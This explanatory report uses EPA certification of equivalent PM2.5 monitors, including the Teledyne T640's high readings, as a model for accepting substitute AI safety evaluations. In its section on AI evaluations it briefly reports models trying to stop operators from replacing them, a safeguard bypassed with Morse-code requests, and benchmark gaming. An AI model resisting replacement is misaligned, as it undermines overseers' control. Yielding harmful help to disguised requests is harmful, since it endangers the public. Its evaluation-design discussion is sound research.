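# EPA equivalent-method certification as a model for accepting alternative AI safety evaluations

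## What a reference method is, and why AI evaluation lacks one

Many safety rules require a measurement and name the method for taking it. When someone proposes a different method, perhaps because it is cheaper or faster, the regulator has to decide whether to accept its results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has answered this question for air monitors since the 1970s by certifying them. It calls the official way of measuring a pollutant the federal reference method (FRM). A manufacturer whose instrument works on another principle can test it against the reference. If the instrument passes, the EPA designates it a federal equivalent method (FEM), and its readings have the same legal standing as those from the reference method.

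AI developers and regulators face a similar question. An AI safety evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards, and companies and governments use the results to judge risk. There may be several tests for the same danger, and someone has to decide when one may replace another. The comparison with air monitoring is this report's own, and it may not hold. The most obvious obstacle is that AI evaluation lacks the kind of official measurement that new air monitoring methods are compared with.

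### Air quality standards and the PM2.5 filter

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits on certain pollutants in outdoor air. The EPA's *NAAQS Table* lists six: carbon monoxide, lead, nitrogen dioxide, ozone, sulfur dioxide and particle pollution. A "primary" standard protects health, including that of asthmatics, children and the elderly. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the agency sets a primary standard. The EPA first publishes a scientific review of the pollutant's effects, then chooses a level "requisite to protect the public health" with a margin of safety.

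PM2.5 means airborne particles up to about 2.5 micrometres across. The primary annual limit is 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³), averaged over three years. The EPA lowered it from 12.0 in 2024. Industry groups and several states sued, and after a change of president the EPA itself asked the court to strike down the rule. The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenges and the EPA's request on June 26, 2026. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule* (2026), business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court on August 28 to review the decision. Jones (2026) wrote in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that the limit was still in place on November 17 and that the EPA's formal decisions on which areas violate it were due in 2027.

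The margins in this dispute are narrow enough that the choice of instrument can determine whether a county complies. Most of the EPA's scientific advisers recommended a limit between 8 and 10 µg/m³, and a minority preferred 10 to 11. A county whose air averages 8.5 meets the standard, but a monitor that reads 10 percent high would report 9.35 and put it in violation.

The reference method for PM2.5 is a weighing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a pump draws outdoor air at a constant rate through an inlet and a separator that removes the larger particles. The remaining particles collect on a Teflon filter for about 24 hours. A technician weighs the filter before and after, each time once it has settled at a controlled temperature and humidity, and then calculates:

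concentration = (mass after − mass before) ÷ volume of air sampled

The sampler takes in roughly 24 cubic metres of air a day, so air at 9 µg/m³ adds about 216 micrograms to the filter. Moisture alone can distort a measurement that small, so the rules allow a filter to gain at most 10 micrograms from a small rise in humidity.

This procedure yields one number a day, and only after someone has taken the filter to a laboratory. Many equivalent methods are automatic instruments that report every hour. The federal regulation *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods*, published online in the eCFR, has a category for these instruments and defines their daily value as the mean of 24 consecutive hourly readings. Such an instrument may infer the particles' mass from the light they scatter instead of weighing them. The EPA requires equivalent methods to give "the same decision making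 quality" when officials determine whether an area meets the standard. Because this requirement concerns decisions, it leaves room for small differences between readings.

To find out whether an hourly instrument, called the candidate method, is good enough, testers run it next to a reference sampler in what the regulations call a collocated comparison. The devices must be close enough to sample the same air but far enough apart that none disturbs the air reaching another. If the candidate reads 9.9, 11.0 and 8.8 on days when the reference sampler gives 9.0, 10.0 and 8.0, it has a bias, a consistent difference from the reference. Random scatter largely cancels out over a year of readings, but a bias like this carries through to the annual average. The EPA's approval tests set limits on both scatter and bias.

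### A quantity that depends on its procedure

The law defines PM2.5 by how it is measured, which settles by definition whether the filter itself might be wrong. Section 53.1 of the regulations, in the eCFR, defines PM2.5 as particulate matter up to a nominal 2.5 micrometres "as measured by" a designated reference or equivalent method, or by a specially approved regional one. The standard uses the same wording. In the text reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025), the limit of 9.0 applies to a concentration measured by a reference method or a designated equivalent.

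This is partly because particles differ in size and in how readily they evaporate, so a filter can lose material while it is collecting more. A procedure that warmed the air or dried the filter more would give a different result. The EPA acknowledges in the Code of Federal Regulations that it is "difficult to define the accuracy of PM2.5 measurements in an absolute sense", so it defines accuracy as agreement with a reference sampler running alongside. PM2.5 mass is thus a method-defined quantity, meaning that the measurement procedure determines its value. Anyone who changes the procedure also changes the quantity, and has no independent true value against which to show that the new procedure is better.

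These two provisions are slightly at odds. The definition counts a reading from a designated equivalent monitor as PM2.5, just like a reading from the filter. But the accuracy rule defines accuracy as agreement with the filter, so a monitor can produce legally valid readings that are biased high.

The convention is useful, and 9.0 has a meaning, because a body of health research reports concentrations on much the same scale. According to the D.C. Circuit, the EPA's advisers disagreed in 2020 over whether to keep the limit at 12.0. Those who wanted a lower one cited studies linking PM2.5 to illness and death in places where long-term levels were already below 12.0. The head of the agency, who kept the limit, was wary of comparing study averages directly with it, but noted that the mean of those averages was 13.5, above the limit. Both arguments work only if a microgram reported in a health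 study is roughly equivalent to one measured at a monitoring station.

### What AI safety evaluations test

AI evaluators measure several different things, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a meeting of more than 100 participants, describes examples of each.

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try to get the most out of it. Some AI companies have tested whether language models make people better at planning biological attacks. Researchers can study this with an uplift trial, a controlled experiment that compares people who have access to the model with people who do not.

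Behaviour evaluations, often called propensity evaluations, measure what a model tends to do when it could do something else. A tester might place a model in a scenario where its operators plan to replace it and see whether it tries to stop them, as some models have.

Safeguard evaluations measure whether a model's training and filters keep it from giving harmful help it is capable of giving. Testers send the model dangerous requests, often disguised, and count how many it refuses. Disguises are hard to foresee. One system reliably gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and researchers discovered this only after its release.

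A model can do well on a safeguard test because it lacks the capability that the safeguard is meant to restrict. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cannot produce a weapon design. Its failure to produce one is therefore no evidence of a working safeguard.

Cost, speed and secrecy are practical reasons to want substitutes for any of these tests. An experiment with human participants needs recruits, supervision and weeks of work, and developers may have replaced the model before the results are in. A set of automatically graded questions can run overnight. A developer may also refuse to hand over a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, for fear of theft, and an outside evaluator may refuse to reveal the questions for fear that the developer will train the model on them. In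 the ideal arrangement for Song and colleagues, neither side sees what the other needs to protect. An outside evaluator under such limits may be unable to repeat the developer's own test and need a different one.

AI evaluation also lacks a reference method because the worst risks are too dangerous to test directly, so every available test for them is a substitute for the event that matters. This problem has no close parallel in air monitoring, where a technician can weigh the actual particles. The direct test of whether a model helps people release a pathogen would be to let them try. No one can run that test, so even the most careful uplift trial stops at a harmless stage of the work, such as writing a plan.

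### No agreed quantity, unit or procedure

Suppose a developer wants to replace a human trial with a cheaper automated test. A regulator would need agreement on what the trial measures, in what unit, and by exactly which steps before it could treat the request as the EPA treats a new monitor.

The quantity is the hardest of these to settle. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that attributes such as capability, robustness and alignment, unlike length or temperature, overlap and lack clear definitions. It draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers form a meaningful scale only if they match real relations among the things measured. One condition is transitivity: if model A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

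A single capability score cannot always represent how models compare across tests. Suppose three models take three tests, and their order from best to worst is A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. Model A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No single score can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Masses on a balance never form such a cycle, which is one reason a regulator can set a mass limit as a single number. An AI regulator might avoid the problem by defining something much narrower than "capability", but that definition would cover less of the danger.

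AI safety evaluation also largely lacks common units. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standardised sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 166 rely solely or mainly on the share of items a model passes or fails. Each share is a percentage of that benchmark's own items, so percentages from different benchmarks are not in a common unit. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their severity grades.

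An example in the same review illustrates how much depends on the choice. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the company Anthropic, refused 80.6 percent of test requests about violence and extremism and 84.8 percent of those involving sexual content. By refusal rate, violence is the weaker spot. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests in real conversations:

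calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

With the paper's prevalence figures of 0.79 percent for violence and 5.93 percent for sexual content, the formula gives about 1.5 unrefused requests per thousand queries for violence and 9 per thousand for sexual content, which reverses the order. The paper's table lists 11.5 and 1.2 per thousand instead, but those values do not follow from the inputs beside them. Neither ranking is a mistake, because the first describes how a model responds to a hostile questioner and the second describes exposure across ordinary use. No authority has ruled which of them "safety" refers to, and neither accounts for how bad an answer would be.

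The PM2.5 rules specify procedure in detail, down to the diameter of the filter, which they fix to within a quarter of a millimetre. No comparable rules bind AI evaluators, so two laboratories could both report that they had tested a model's values after following quite different procedures. Song and colleagues found in 2025 that measurement in AI risk assessment generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision. They cite work in which simple choices of experimental design produced very different results about a model's values.

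The underlying problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A test for deception might instead measure a model's skill at recognising tests. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it does. They also found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks test only for known risks, using fixed items, and that just two are designed to find risks nobody had anticipated. These counts exclude other kinds of testing, such as trials with human participants, so they do not describe AI evaluation as a whole. But benchmarks are the sort of cheap, repeatable test that a developer would be most likely to offer as a substitute.

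An official procedure can define a workable quantity even when no single definition is naturally correct, as with PM2.5. A regulator could likewise define a model's "hacking capability," for legal purposes, as its score on a named test. Evaluators could then compare candidate methods with that test. But they would still lack evidence linking a given score to a given amount of damage, which the health studies provide for PM2.5. Without such evidence, a successful comparison would show that two tests agree, but not whether either one tracks the danger.

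An official AI test would also be vulnerable to gaming. A developer who knows the official questions can train a model to do well on them, which raises the score without reducing the danger. The EPA's filter doesn't have this problem, because the particles over a city stay the same whichever filter the agency specifies.

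## How the EPA certifies an equivalent method

The EPA approves air monitors under Title 40, Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a rule it first issued in 1975. *Revised Requirements for Designation of Reference and Equivalent Methods for PM2.5* (1997) extended the procedure to fine particles. At first the agency chose the tests for continuous monitors, automatic instruments that report every hour, case by case. *Revisions to Ambient Air Monitoring Regulations* (2006) replaced this with a fixed field test.

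The FPM-377C, from the Japanese company DKK-TOA, is a recent example. Instead of weighing the particles it collects, it infers their mass from how much they weaken a beam of beta radiation. In April 2025 the EPA published a notice designating it an equivalent method for PM2.5.

### From application to public list

The manufacturer runs the tests and sends the EPA the data. Under the rules in the eCFR, an application includes a description of the instrument with design drawings, the operating manual, the test data, and calibration records for the test equipment. The applicant must state that the tested units represent the product and explain how it will ensure that later units perform the same way. Spreadsheets must be unlocked so that reviewers can inspect them fully.

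The EPA can check this evidence in two ways. A manufacturer that applies agrees to let EPA staff watch any of the required tests. The agency can also demand an instrument and run its own tests, including some that are not in the regulations, and the manufacturer may watch those. The EPA does not have to do either, so it can approve a monitor on the manufacturer's data alone. Self-testing is less risky here than it would be for an AI developer, because the manufacturer does not choose the reference method and anyone with the same equipment could repeat the comparison.

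The EPA has 120 days to approve an application, reject it, or ask for more information or data. If it asks for more, the 120 days start again when the material arrives. The agency received the FPM-377C application on October 22, 2023 and published its approval 533 days later, without explaining the delay. DKK-TOA's application for a pair of monitors that together measure coarser particles took only 105 days. Both monitors were approved models, and one was the FPM-377C. A rejected applicant can submit new data, ask for reconsideration, or ask the EPA to repeat any of its own tests that strongly influenced the decision.

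Approval takes effect when the EPA publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Until then, the manufacturer may not advertise or sell the instrument as an equivalent method. The notice for the FPM-377C specifies the air inlet, the permitted particle separators, the earliest acceptable firmware version and two calibration settings. One of these settings, the "slope factor", must be 1.242. If this number multiplies the raw reading, as its name suggests, some of the monitor's agreement with the filter comes from calibration. A fixed multiplier can correct an error that is always the same percentage, but not one that changes with the weather or the type of particle. The notice gives no test results, so buyers cannot use it to find out how far the monitor differs from the reference.

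Every unit sold must carry a permanent label showing its approved status, and the EPA adds the method to a public list. The latest edition, *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2026), came out on July 28. The EPA numbers its designations in one sequence across all pollutants, and the newest is number 275. This number only roughly indicates the list's length, because the EPA deletes cancelled methods.

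The newest PM2.5 entry is the OPX 1025, an optical monitor from Met One. It was one of four methods in a July notice that Wright (2026) summarised in *Equivalent Test Methods/Clean Air Act*. An earlier optical monitor, the Teledyne T640, turned out to read too high. Agencies had adopted it widely after its approval in July 2016, according to AAPCA (2026), an association of state and local air agencies.

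The programme has also moved within the EPA. In 2006 the agency gave its Office of Research and Development responsibility for reviewing applications, "to ensure objectivity and a sound scientific basis for decisions". The contact in the EPA's *List of Designated Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2024) was still a research centre, the Center for Environmental Measurements and Modeling. The 2026 list comes from the Air Quality Assessment Division of the Office of State Air Partnerships, part of the EPA's air office. Under the regulations as of June 2026, applicants still had to write to the research centre.

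### Three classes of method

The EPA sorts candidate methods for PM2.5 into three classes by how far they depart from the reference sampler. A Class I method uses a filter sampler with only minor changes from the reference design. A Class II method also collects particles on a filter and weighs them, but its sampler differs substantially. A Class III method is an automatic monitor that can report at least hourly, such as the FPM-377C.

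Methods that differ more from the reference method need more testing because less of the evidence about the reference method applies to them. A Class I sampler has nearly the same inlet, filter and weighing procedure as the reference, so testers mainly need to show that each change makes no significant difference. A beta monitor or an optical monitor responds to a different physical property of the particles, so its readings could match the filter's in one city but not in another where the particles are different.

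All three classes face a collocated comparison. Testers plot the candidate's readings against the reference's and fit a straight line:

candidate reading = slope × reference reading + intercept

The slope and intercept together describe the candidate method's bias. A slope of 1.10 means that the candidate's reading rises by 1.10 µg/m³ for each 1 µg/m³ rise in the reference reading. The intercept is a fixed amount that the candidate adds or subtracts at every concentration.

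| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sites | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Minimum valid comparisons, all sites | 10 | 46 | 115 |
| Maximum scatter between identical candidate units | no separate limit | 10% | 15% |
| Permitted slope | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Largest permitted intercept (µg/m³) | ±1.0 | ±1.5 | ±2.0 |

Class III monitors therefore face the most field testing but have the loosest limits. The EPA justifies the looser limits by pointing out that these monitors run continuously. Many filter samplers run only every third or sixth day, so their annual average depends partly on which days they sample. A monitor that runs every day avoids this sampling error, so the EPA allows it more measurement error. The argument works well for random scatter but is weaker for bias, which averaging does not remove.

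Laboratory tests also depend on the design. A Class II sampler may need wind-tunnel tests, although the applicant can replace some of them with the longer Class III field test. A Class III monitor must pass any of the reference sampler's engineering checks that apply to it, such as those for leaks, airflow and power cuts. The EPA can add tests for particular features. For a monitor with an unusual inlet, for instance, the applicant would probably have to show that it draws in particles properly.

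The three classes do not cover every possible instrument. Class III originally included anything that did not fit the first two, but in 2006 the EPA narrowed it to monitors that take readings at least once an hour. The agency judged that other types were unlikely to be practical or commercially viable, and that writing tests for them would make the rules too complicated. A device that produced one daily value without weighing a filter would now have no class to apply under.

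### The Class III field test

The field test takes place in four parts of the country with different kinds of air. Site A is in the Los Angeles basin or California's Central Valley, where PM2.5 is high and contains a lot of nitrates and organic compounds that evaporate easily. Site B is a cold, windy and dusty western city at higher elevation, such as Denver or Salt Lake City. Site C is a midwestern city with high nitrates and large swings in temperature, and site D is a humid northeastern or mid-Atlantic city with high sulfate. The applicant runs five campaigns, two at site A in winter and summer, one each at B and C in winter, and one at D in summer.

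In each campaign, three reference samplers and three candidate monitors run side by side, with their inlets at the same height and no more than four metres apart. The campaign must produce at least 23 valid days. A valid day needs at least two good readings from each type of instrument and a reference average between 3 and 200 µg/m³. The 23-day minimum comes from *Criteria for Designation of Equivalence Methods for Continuous Surveillance of PM2.5* (2004), the draft report in which the EPA worked out the test. The report planned for 30 days and required usable data on three quarters of them.

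Testers discard a reference reading that differs too much from the other two. If more than one does, they discard the whole day. They may not apply this rule to the candidate monitor, so its erratic readings stay in the data. An applicant may continue past 23 days to improve the comparison, provided it submits every valid day. This requirement prevents the applicant from hiding bad days, but the applicant can still stop when the results look best.

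The candidate then has to meet four limits at each site separately:

- Its three units must agree with one another to within 15 percent, using a kind of average of the daily scatter. The reference samplers must agree to within 10 percent, or the applicant has to fix them before going on.
- The slope must be between 0.90 and 1.10.
- The intercept must be between 15.05 − 17.32 × slope and 15.05 − 13.20 × slope, and never beyond ±2.0 µg/m³.
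- The correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, must be at least 0.93. The minimum rises to 0.95 at sites where daily concentrations vary widely, because a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Some commenters on the 2006 proposal worried that a monitor that read high in summer and low in winter might pass, because the errors would cancel when testers combined the two seasons. The EPA replied that the correlation limit should catch such a monitor, and that testers combine seasons only at site A.

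A simple calculation supports the agency. Suppose a monitor reads 15 percent high in one season and 15 percent low in the other, with no random scatter. Suppose the reference readings have the same mean in both seasons and a standard deviation of half that mean. The combined slope is exactly 1.00, but the monitor fails because the correlation is only 0.948. With errors of 10 percent, the correlation is 0.976 and the monitor passes, but errors that small are within the slope limit anyway.

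The untested seasons are a bigger weakness. No one has to test at sites B or C in summer, or at site D in winter. The EPA had proposed a winter campaign in the East, but replaced it with one in the Midwest after commenters persuaded it to add that region, which kept the total at five campaigns. It said testing every combination of place and season would cost too much. Yet approval generally covers the whole country, including regions such as the Southeast and the Pacific Northwest where no campaign is required.

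A 23-day campaign also leaves considerable uncertainty about the slope. The EPA's 2004 draft roughly estimated the slope's 95 percent confidence interval at ±0.12 when the candidate units have 15 percent scatter and daily concentrations vary by only 30 percent around their mean. That is wider than the permitted range of ±0.10. At such a site, a monitor with a true slope of 1.15 would have about a one-in-five chance of an estimated slope below 1.10. With 46 days and concentrations that vary by 50 percent, the interval shrinks to ±0.05.

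A candidate monitor must pass at all four sites, so one that reads well above the limit everywhere is very unlikely to pass by luck. A monitor that reads high in only one kind of air is more likely to do so, because it needs luck at only one site.

### What the limits allow

A monitor can pass the field test and still be noticeably biased at the current annual limit of 9.0 µg/m³. Take one with a slope of 1.10. The formulas put its intercept between −4.00 and +0.53, and the cap raises the lower figure to −2.0. An intercept of +0.5 therefore passes. When the reference reads 9.0, this monitor reads:

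1.10 × 9.0 + 0.5 = 10.4 µg/m³

That is about 16 percent too high. A county whose air averaged 7.8 by the filter would record 9.1 on this monitor and violate the standard. The permitted range is wider still at some other slopes:

| Slope | Permitted intercept (µg/m³) | Reading when the reference reads 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −0.54 to +2.00 | 7.56 to 10.10 |
| 1.00 | −2.00 to +1.85 | 7.00 to 10.85 |
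| 1.10 | −2.00 to +0.53 | 7.90 to 10.43 |

These are the worst cases the rules permit. A monitor would be this far off everywhere only if it were near the edge of the range at every site, and most approved monitors may be much closer to the reference.

The limits are loose at 9.0 because the EPA designed them in 2006 for an annual standard of 15 µg/m³. Together, the two intercept formulas require the reference to read between 13.20 and 17.32 at the point on the fitted line where the candidate reads 15.05. The EPA presumably chose 15.05 because it is the lowest average that rounds to 15.1, just over the old standard. So the formulas control the candidate's error more directly near 15 than at lower concentrations.

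The equivalent figure for today's limit is 9.05. Under the present rules, an approved monitor could read 9.05 when the reference reads anything from about 7.1 to 11.2. That range runs from 21 percent below the new threshold to 24 percent above it, compared with 12 percent below to 15 percent above for the old one.

The ±2.0 cap limits this problem. The EPA added the cap because commenters feared large errors in clean air, though the agency considered the original formulas adequate for judging compliance with the limit then in force. It also warned that a fitted intercept may not describe how a monitor behaves at very low concentrations, since the test does not require measurements on very clean days. This warning matters less at 9 µg/m³ than near zero.

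The EPA last amended the table of limits in March 2024, the year it lowered the annual standard to 9.0, but it kept the intercept formulas built around 15.05. The same formulas appear in a J. J. Keller copy of the table that still has some older concentration thresholds. If the EPA scaled the formulas down in proportion to the new standard, the highest permitted intercept at a slope of 1.10 would be about +0.3, and the monitor in the example would fail.

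### How the EPA derived the limits

The EPA worked out the intercept formulas from the number of wrong decisions it was willing to accept, a type of target it calls a data quality objective. The calculation is in the EPA's 2004 draft, prepared by the research contractor Battelle.

The draft starts from a "gray zone", a range of true concentrations around the limit in which monitoring cannot reliably show whether an area complies. For reference samplers running every sixth day, the EPA had already accepted a zone from 12.2 to 18.8 µg/m³. An area with a true average of 12.2 has about a 5 percent chance of appearing to violate the limit of 15, and an area at 18.8 has about the same chance of appearing to meet it.

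Battelle then looked for combinations of slope and intercept that would keep a monitor running every third day within the same zone. It simulated such a monitor with 10 percent scatter and 10 percent bias, and got a gray zone from 12.64 to 18.16. These figures show how much the measured average varies by chance once bias is taken out:

15.05 ÷ (0.9 × 18.16) = 0.92

15.05 ÷ (1.1 × 12.64) = 1.08

In other words, about one time in twenty the average comes out at least 8 percent too low, and about one time in twenty at least 8 percent too high. Applying these factors to the edges of the accepted zone gives the numbers in the formulas:

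0.92 × 18.8 ≈ 17.3

1.08 × 12.2 ≈ 13.2

Calculating from the published inputs without rounding the intermediate steps gives 17.31 and 13.21, which match the regulation's 17.32 and 13.20 to within 0.01. Differences that small are unsurprising because the simulation gives slightly different results each time it runs.

The assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the arithmetic. The 5 percent error rate applies only at the edges of the gray zone. An area with a true average of 14 complied with the old limit, but the monitor in the earlier example would have read 15.9 there and shown a violation almost every year. The gray zone was a policy choice, based on how filter samplers performed when they ran infrequently. A continuous monitor could have met a stricter target because it runs every day.

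This way of deriving the required agreement between two methods may still be useful outside air monitoring, because it starts from the decision that depends on them. To use it for AI evaluations, a regulator would first need a score threshold that triggers consequences and an acceptable rate of wrong decisions on each side of it.

### The pass rule for gas analysers

Analysers for gases such as ozone and carbon monoxide undergo different laboratory tests, because a laboratory can produce air containing a known amount of the gas. The tests cover properties such as electrical noise, drift, response time and interference from other substances, and each property has a numerical limit.

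Testers first run each test seven times. The analyser passes if every result is within the limit and fails if three or more are outside it. If one or two are outside it, the testers run the test eight more times, and the analyser passes only if no more than two of the 15 results are outside the limit.

Under this rule, an analyser can pass despite an occasional bad result but usually fails if bad results are frequent. If each repeat independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the analyser passes the test about 97 percent of the time. At a 20 percent chance of failure it passes 44 percent of the time, and at 30 percent only 16 percent. Splitting the test into two rounds means testers don't have to run 15 repeats on every good analyser, while borderline ones still get more testing.

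Testers also compare gas analysers with the reference method on outdoor air, using a similar rule. For ozone, they make 14 hourly comparisons, then 18 more if one or two of the first 14 fail. A comparison fails if the two readings differ by more than a set amount, which is 0.02 parts per million at low ozone concentrations. Testers may add gas to reach the higher concentrations, as long as at least 80 percent of the sample is still outdoor air.

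### Duties after approval

Approval comes with continuing obligations, and the EPA can cancel it if any of them are broken. PM2.5 instruments must come from a factory registered under ISO 9001, an international quality management standard, or from one with an equivalent system that the EPA has approved. Each instrument must stay within its performance limits for at least a year after delivery, if the owner maintains it according to the manual. These rules address the risk, present in any approval based on a few test units, that later units will be worse.

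The manufacturer must also keep a list of buyers and notify them within 30 days if the EPA cancels the designation or requires an adjustment. This duty ends seven years after the original approval, regardless of when the customer bought the instrument. For the FPM-377C it ends in April 2032, so someone who buys one in the summer of 2031 will be covered for less than a year.

A manufacturer that wants to change an approved instrument must report the change to the EPA first, even if it only alters operating or maintenance instructions in the manual. The agency has 90 days to respond. It can extend the existing approval to the new version, issue a new designation, refuse, or ask for more information or tests. If it asks for more, the 90 days restart when the material arrives. The manufacturer may not sell the modified version as an equivalent method while it waits.

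Many changes are small. In February 2026, for example, the EPA updated seven Met One designations because the manufacturer was discontinuing a flow meter. But small changes can add up over the life of a designation. The list gives nine modification dates between 2009 and 2025 for Met One's BAM 1020, a beta monitor that the EPA approved for larger particles in 1998. The regulations do not require a new field test after each change, so the EPA decides what evidence it needs.

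Software updates make it harder to track what a designation covers. The approval for the FPM-377C covers the named firmware version "or later", so new firmware can run under the existing designation. The manufacturer must still report any modification in advance. The EPA announces new methods in the Federal Register but publishes approved modifications only through updates to its list.

### Cancellation

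The EPA can begin cancelling a designation if it finds that a representative instrument does not fully meet the requirements of Part 53 or that the manufacturer has broken a condition of the designation. It sends the manufacturer its reasons and publishes a notice. The manufacturer then has at least 60 days to show that the instrument complies, fix the problem or begin a programme of adjustments.

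During the same 60 days, the manufacturer or anyone else with an interest can request a hearing. The EPA grants one if the request raises a substantial question of fact. Witnesses testify under oath, and the parties can cross-examine them. The presiding officer's decision becomes final unless, within 30 days, someone appeals to the head of the agency or the head decides to review it. If the EPA has granted a hearing, it cannot cancel the designation until the hearing and any appeal or review are over. A separate procedure, in section 53.16, applies when the agency replaces the reference method itself.

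These protections make sense for a company whose product depends on the designation, but they can let a faulty monitor keep its approval for months while the case proceeds. The EPA can usually choose whether to open a case. The main exception is when a factory loses its ISO 9001 status. The manufacturer must report the loss within 30 days, and the EPA must then issue a preliminary finding. State agencies that run the monitors can send the EPA evidence of a problem, but Part 53 gives them no way to force it to open a case.

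In 2006 some commenters asked the EPA to make continued approval of Class II samplers depend on regular comparisons with the reference method at local monitoring sites. They argued that particles vary more from place to place than the approval tests can represent. The agency declined, saying that routine quality checks by states would help keep the data sound and that it could cancel any designation if it saw that monitors were not meeting its data quality objectives.

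The text of the cancellation rule is narrower than that assurance. It applies only if a monitor fails to meet Part 53 or a condition of its designation is broken. A monitor with a slope of 1.10 and an intercept of +0.5 meets the Part 53 limits on bias, so the EPA could have difficulty cancelling its designation merely because it reads 10.4 where the filter reads 9.0.

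## The Teledyne T640, a certified monitor that read too high

The EPA approved the Teledyne T640 for measuring PM2.5 in July 2016. In state networks, it read about 20 percent higher than the filter samplers next to it, and agencies reported this almost from the start. The EPA approved a correction in April 2023 and applied it to old readings in May 2024. The monitor has stayed approved throughout, though several states say it still reads too high.

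### Nearly seven years to a correction

The T640 is an optical monitor made by the American company Teledyne Advanced Pollution Instrumentation. A variant, the T640X, also measures larger particles, and most figures for the T640 cover both. Early users liked the T640 because it needed little maintenance, used few consumables and gave precise hourly readings, according to the *Supplemental Information* that the EPA (2024) issued with the data correction. In *PM2.5 FRM and FEM Network and Method Update*, EPA official Hanley (2024) counted 31 of the monitors in state networks in 2017, 122 in 2018 and 401 in 2023, when they made up 45 percent of the country's continuous equivalent monitors.

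The T640's good precision may have made it look more trustworthy than it was. In 2023 the scatter between two T640s running side by side was about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for reference samplers and 14 percent for the BAM 1020, a common beta monitor. An agency that checked one T640 against another would have found nothing wrong, because both read too high.

Agencies that compared it with other instruments found a problem. Oregon installed six T640Xs in 2018 and 2019 and soon found them reading 20 to 70 percent higher than its other instruments. Officials told Teledyne and two EPA offices, but attempts to fix the monitors failed. Klamath Falls, an Oregon town already in violation of a PM2.5 standard, got an inflated official average, and its work to reduce emissions was "seemingly invalidated". This account comes from comments by air agencies in the Northwest, quoted in the *Request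 for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026) by the NR3 Coalition, an alliance of manufacturers, mining companies and crop processors.

In March 2022 the EPA's outside science advisers told the agency that "the FEM bias needs to be addressed". They suggested letting states develop their own correction factors, or revising the limits on slope and intercept that new monitors must meet. The EPA did neither and instead proposed a rule allowing calibration with network data, but the correction came from Teledyne.

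Teledyne compared T640s with the reference samplers that states ran beside them and fitted a formula, called the Network Data Alignment. It then applied to the EPA under the ordinary procedure for modifying an approved instrument. After the EPA agreed, Teledyne released the formula as a firmware update in June 2023. States did not have to install it. That month, Hanley (2023) told agencies in *Modification to Teledyne T640 and T640x PM Federal Equivalent Methods (FEMs)* that readings from the old firmware were "still valid" and that the EPA would not correct them.

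The EPA changed its mind within a year. In February 2024, the month it announced the new annual limit of 9.0 µg/m³, it proposed to correct every T640 reading since 2017. EPA's *Update of PM2.5 Data From T640/T640X PM Mass Monitors* (2024) finalized the correction on May 16. Officials would use three years of data to judge whether areas met the new limit, and many of those readings were uncorrected. The EPA's database keeps both the original and corrected readings, and a state could opt out for any site where it showed that the original readings were better.

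The correction was large enough to affect compliance. Gantt (2024), in *PM Data Analysis*, mapped how much it lowered each site's design value, the three-year average that officials compare with the limit. The map groups the reductions into bands, from less than 0.25 to more than 1 µg/m³.

### How light scattering misjudges mass

In the T640, air flows through a beam of light, and the instrument estimates the size of each particle from the light it scatters. It then adds up the volumes and multiplies by an assumed density. For round particles:

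mass = density × (π ÷ 6) × sum of diameters cubed

Cubing the diameter magnifies small errors. If the instrument overestimated every particle's diameter by 6 percent, the calculated mass would be 19 percent too high, since 1.06³ is about 1.19.

The amount of light a particle scatters also depends on its shape and composition. Khan, Emerson and Mentz (2024), in *Evaluation of Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Concentrations*, point out that these instruments assume all particles have the same optical properties. The assumption fails partly because many particles absorb moisture from humid air and swell. They then scatter more light, although the water is not part of the mass a technician would weigh on a conditioned filter. The T640 therefore warms the air to dry it, aiming for a relative humidity of 35 percent. Too much drying makes the monitor read too low, because it also drives off particle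 material that a filter might have kept.

Smoke is harder to correct for. In 2023 Long and colleagues, from the EPA and the US Forest Service, published tests of the T640 in a chamber filled with ammonium sulfate particles and with smoke from burning plant matter. In a passage that the NR3 Coalition quotes, they report "large positive and negative artifacts", meaning the monitor could read far too high or far too low. No fixed multiplier can correct errors in both directions. They warned that these errors could make an area appear to violate the standard and could mislead the public during wildfires. The Part 53 field test does not require measurements in smoky air, so a monitor can be approved without its manufacturer discovering the problem.

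### The size of the bias

The bias depends partly on who runs the reference sampler. States run their own, and the EPA also audits a selection of sites each year by bringing in a portable one. Hanley's slides compare both with readings from 2021 to 2023:

| Instrument | Bias against EPA audit samplers | Bias against state reference samplers |
|---|---|---|
| State reference samplers | −6.0% | – |
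| BAM 1020 | −3.0% | +4.0% |
| T640, original | +10.8% | +25.4% |
| T640X, original | +14.0% | +22.8% |
| T640, with new firmware | +9.8% | +8.9% |
| T640X, with new firmware | +6.4% | +6.3% |
| T640, old data recalculated | −5.2% | +5.8% |
| T640X, old data recalculated | −3.9% | +6.0% |

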